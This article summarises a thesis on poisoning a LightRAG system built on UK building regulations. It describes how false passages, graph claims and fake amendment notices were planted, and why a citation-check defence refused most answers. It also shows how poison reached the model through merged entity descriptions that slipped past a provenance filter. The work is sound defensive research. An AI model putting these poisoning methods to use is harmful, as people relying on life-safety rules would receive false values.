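Some subjects have official sources that are easy to identify. The UK government publishes the Approved Documents, which give guidance on meeting building regulations, and an operator could limit a question-answering system to them. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) built such a system, poisoned it, and tested three defences in every combination. Some of the defences stopped the attacks mainly by refusing to answer.

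The source is a master's thesis from Swiss UMEF in Geneva, dated November 2026. One person wrote the questions, built the attacks and defences, and analysed the results, and a thesis isn't peer reviewed as a conference paper is. But the author registered the hypotheses, tests and pass marks on 4 October 2026, before running the first attack, and reports the predictions that failed. The registration is a frozen file with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later edits, though the thesis mentions no public registry that could confirm the date.

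### The questions and the attacks

The system used LightRAG on two long documents, the merged Approved Documents and a government manual. Each of the 150 questions is based on a specific provision, and 93 of them concern life safety. One asks for the minimum widths of escape stairs in three situations, and the correct answers are 1,000, 1,100 and 800 mm. An attack succeeded only if the answer contained the attacker's value, contained none of the correct values, and wasn't a refusal. The system answered each question three times, and the majority result counted.

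The text attack followed PoisonedRAG. Each poisoned passage repeated the question and then stated a false rule in the style of the regulations. With five passages per question, the attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions. Even with one passage per question, the system retrieved the poison every time, but more passages made the attack succeed more often.

The graph attack, adapted from GRAGPoison, targeted something that appears in several parts of the regulations, such as hot water, and planted a false claim about where a rule applies. It succeeded on 22 of the 150 questions, fewer than the text attack, although the thesis had predicted it would do better. There were 20 questions on which only the text attack succeeded and nine on which only the graph attack did, a difference that could be chance (two-sided p = 0.06).

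This was also a weakened GRAGPoison. According to the thesis, Liang and colleagues found that the most influential part of their cover story was the claim that the false relation is more recent. The graph attack left this claim out, because the thesis tested it separately. (The thesis lists the GRAGPoison paper in the proceedings of the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, so its numbers have probably now been through peer review.)

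The scoring rule explains part of the gap between 22 successes in 150 and the roughly 90% rates in the GRAGPoison paper, which counted any wrong answer as a success. In the thesis, 50% to 52% of answers lacked the correct value under the graph attack, and 60% to 62% lacked it under the text attack.

A third attack planted fake notices saying that a 2026 amendment had changed a rule. The author tried three cases on two indexes, and all 18 answers repeated the false value as the current rule. In one case, a typical answer gave the correct stair width of 800 mm, then said that the amendment had raised it to 900 mm. Anyone who followed that answer would use the attacker's number. The attack success rate was still zero, because every answer also gave the old value and so did not count as a success.

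Users couldn't have relied on the model's confidence to spot the wrong answers. In a separate run with the text attack, the model rated its own answers from 1 to 5. Of the 134 answers to targeted questions that it rated 5, only 11.9% were fully correct.

### Three layers in eight combinations

Before the model sees the evidence, the provenance filter ranks text chunks by relevance, trust and oddities such as unusual length or style. A chunk from a file on an approved list, with a matching digital fingerprint, gets a trust score of 2. A chunk from any other file gets −1, which pushes it out of the 20 available places. The filter doesn't check whether the text is true. Unlike the simulated trust scores in the GRAGPoison experiments, an approved list doesn't require the operator to know which texts are poisoned.

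The graph check compares numbers in the retrieved relations with a table of 145 trusted entries taken from the official text, and deletes relations that contradict the table. The entries cover about half of the questions.

The citation check runs after the model writes its answer. A small language model compares each sentence with the evidence it cites and decides whether the evidence supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. If any evidence contradicts a sentence, or none supports it, the system replaces the answer with advice to consult the original document.

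Each layer can be on or off, which gives eight combinations. The author tested all eight (a full factorial design) against the graph attack, with 72 poisoned questions and 78 clean ones. This design shows whether one layer's effect depends on the others. In the table, a refusal counts as an incorrect answer.

| Layers running | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Clean accuracy |
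|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Provenance | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Citation | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Provenance and graph | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Provenance and citation | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| Graph and citation | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | about 26% |

(The last clean-accuracy figure is an estimate from the thesis's totals. It counts every answer separately, while the others use the majority of three.)

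A defence passed if it cut attack success to 7.9% or less, half the undefended rate. Six of the seven combinations of defence layers passed. But the four that included the citation check refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and their accuracy on clean questions fell by 58 to 74 points. With all three layers running, no attack succeeded, but the system answered fewer poisoned questions correctly than it did with no defence.

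When the author ran the same attack again with all three layers on, attack success fell from 15.7% to zero. Over the same answers, the share without the correct value rose from 52.8% to 88.4%, mostly because of refusals. An untargeted measure that counts refusals as successes for the attacker would therefore make the full defence look worse than no defence.

The citation check never detected a contradiction in the registered runs. Every refusal followed a verdict that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted a sentence. Part of the problem was that LightRAG's references point to whole files, and the two official files contained 850 chunks in total, so the check compared each sentence with a lot of unrelated text. With references to exact passages, and a strictness setting calibrated on clean questions as in TopoGuard, the check might refuse far less often.

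Even with exact references, some wrong answers would still pass the citation check, because a planted passage does support the false claim in it. Without the provenance filter, 110 of the 115 wrong answers that passed the citation check cited a planted passage. The checking model also assigned higher confidence to those answers than to correct ones.

The layers interfered with each other too. On its own, the provenance filter raised the share of poisoned questions answered correctly by 43.5 points. Adding it to the citation check gave a gain of only 14.8 points, because the citation check refused many of the answers the filter had corrected. Removing one layer at a time from the full system, a common shortcut, would have measured the filter's contribution as only 9.7 points.

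The graph check changed the share by less than 3 points in either direction, which is within the normal variation between runs. The attack used false claims about where rules apply, which can't be checked against a table of trusted numbers.

### How filtered text still reached the model

The provenance filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy in its registered test on clean questions. The lower confidence limit was a loss of 4.64 points, just within the permitted 5. The trust score couldn't have done harm in this test, because every clean document was on the approved list and so got the same score.

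The filter also penalises chunks that rank highly in one kind of search but don't appear in another. In a registered variant, this comparison used LightRAG's global search, which looks for broad themes, instead of its local search for particular entities. Accuracy fell by 32 points. One likely reason is that a search for themes often misses the single paragraph that answers a detailed question, so the filter penalised good evidence.

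A fairer test of whether the filter hurts accuracy uses a genuine document that isn't on the list yet. The author wrote 20 questions that depended on a real 2026 amendment. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 17 with it indexed but unlisted, and 16 with it listed. The filter seemed harmless only because it wasn't keeping the unlisted amendment out. The amendment's wording was distinctive enough to trace in 16 of the questions. It reached the model through entity or relation descriptions in 14 of those, and never through a text chunk.

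LightRAG builds its graph from every document during indexing, and merges statements about an entity from different documents into one description. The filter runs later and removes only chunks. Suppose someone plants a page that gives Ada Lindqvist's birthplace as Sundby. The filter can keep that page out of the model's context, but "born in Sundby" may already be part of Ada's description. LightRAG can trace an entity back to its source chunks, but the merged description doesn't record which document supplied which statement.

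The poison reached the model by the same route. With the filter running and the citation check off, a few attacks still succeeded, and none of those answers cited a planted passage. For two of these questions, the author captured everything the model received, three times each. The false claim appeared in the descriptions all six times and never in the text chunks. Two questions are too few to show how often this happens across the whole set.

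Another comparison suggests that the graph made the text attack more damaging. With graph retrieval off, the system answered 53 of 75 targeted questions (71%) correctly. With it on, the system answered correctly at most 40% of the time from the same poisoned index. According to the thesis, the runs weren't a matched comparison, because each question was asked once in one and three times in the other. That difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but the two modes may also have retrieved different chunks.

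To close this route, the operator would have to reject unlisted documents before indexing. This would also keep out genuine amendments until someone approved them, and the system would presumably go back to answering about 3 of the 20 amendment questions correctly.

### An attacker who knows the defences

The author also built a version of the graph attack against each layer. One made the planted text look more relevant and ordinary to get past the provenance filter. Another falsified a quantity that the trusted table didn't include, and the last put supporting text beside the false claim to satisfy the citation check.

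None of the new versions beat the ordinary graph attack, even with no defence running. With all three layers on, the provenance filter removed every planted chunk, so the experiment couldn't show whether the new versions would have fooled the other layers. A further test against the citation check alone also found no gain, but that check refused about 98% of poisoned questions under the ordinary attack, which left little room for any attack to succeed.

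These results are therefore weak evidence that the defences can resist an attacker who adapts. The author had planned to let the attacker revise its text after each verdict from the citation check, but never connected that step. No version of the attack was designed to get false claims into the graph's descriptions, the one route still open.

### Rules for comparing defences

A system that refuses every question would have an attack success rate of zero. A study should therefore also report refusals, accuracy on clean questions, and the share of poisoned questions answered correctly, counting refusals as wrong.

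Studies should also keep the questions on which the attack failed. In the thesis, the undefended system still answered 42.1% of poisoned questions correctly, and the full defence reduced this to 16.7%. Testing only the questions on which the attack succeeded would have missed this loss, because those answers were already wrong.

Competing defences need to be tested against the same attack and on the same questions, and a defence with several parts needs tests of those parts in combination. The table applies these rules to the four main defences covered so far.

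| | HoG-GRAG | TopoGuard | ReliableRAG | Socrates-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Rebuilt GRAGPoison | One document swapped for an unrelated one | One false document added | Several copies of a false claim |
| Questions | HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two hops | HotpotQA and MuSiQue | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue | 48 invented worlds |
| Failed attacks | Left out | Kept, but not identified | Kept | Kept |
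| Result under attack | 61–85% corrected, probably of flagged questions only | 33% detected on HotpotQA, 6% on MuSiQue | 20–40% exact match with the evaluator's scores | 45 of 48 correct, none wrong |
| Refusals | No count for failed repairs | Depend on the response to an alarm | Exact match counts them as wrong | 3 of 48 |
| Clean questions | 97.7–99% correct, after removing those the system got wrong | 0.5–0.9% false alarms, no answer accuracy | 19–50% exact match for ordinary RAG | None |
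| Tests of separate parts | None for the detector | Scores with and without names | Parts removed, with perfect credibility scores | Search instructions only |

The table can't be used to rank the defences because each column uses a different attack. Even the HotpotQA results variously measure corrected answers, detected swaps and exact matches. HoG-GRAG's figures also make its overall effect look larger than it is, since its reconstructed recovery rate across all poisoned questions is only 43% to 67%.

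TopoGuard's alarm doesn't by itself determine what the user receives. Besides a slower second check, Dahal and Xiong suggest telling the model to be cautious about claims that link documents, or retrieving again under tighter similarity limits. These responses would lead to different rates of refusal and correct answers, and the detection results don't show which would work best.

ReliableRAG's exact-match score is a useful measure of accuracy for an operator, but a refusal and a confident false answer lower it equally. Jiang and colleagues kept all the questions, including those the planted document didn't affect, so their results reflect any harm the method did to answers that were already correct.

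Zhao and colleagues separate wrong answers from abstentions for Socrates-RAG. But both search methods they compared used the signed-record check, so the results don't show how many wrong answers the check prevented. Running each method with and without the check, four combinations in all, would show this.

### What this means for a hop-level check

The thesis reviews HoG-GRAG but didn't test it or any other hop-level check, so its results can only suggest how one might behave.

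A hop-level check could find conflicts that the three layers missed if it reads the entity and relation descriptions. Suppose the filter removes the page about Sundby, but Ada's description still mentions both Sundby and Norrvik. The check would find two birthplaces and flag the conflict. But if the language model kept only Sundby when it merged the sources, the description would support one answer and the hop could pass.

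HoG-GRAG's repair would have trouble even after a correct alarm, because it searches a graph containing the same descriptions. Its tie-break favours an answer whose evidence the repair used at an earlier hop. Suppose Norrvik's merged description mentions Ada's birth, the true founding year of 1621, and a planted date of 1834. The repair may use that description to find her birthplace, and the tie-break would then favour both years equally. The description would not show which year came from an approved source.

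The alarms would probably also have different causes from those in HoG-GRAG's own tests, where most were hop failures. The building-regulations system retrieved much more than those tests did, and planted passages mostly appeared beside the correct evidence instead of replacing it. Its graph was also about three times as dense, averaging 3.8 relations per entity. A hop check would therefore be more likely to find two answers than none.

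Genuine amendments and other outdated records would then cause false alarms. The question about the width of escape stairs, which has three correct answers, would also cause them unless the system split it carefully. Many of the other questions require looking up only one provision, so there is no later hop to test the answer.

Storing the source of each statement in a description would help. A hop check could then list Norrvik and Sundby with their source documents, and ignore an answer that came only from an unlisted document. Deleting every description that an unlisted document contributed to would be simpler, but an attacker could then erase the description of any entity just by mentioning it. Rebuilding the description from approved documents would avoid that.
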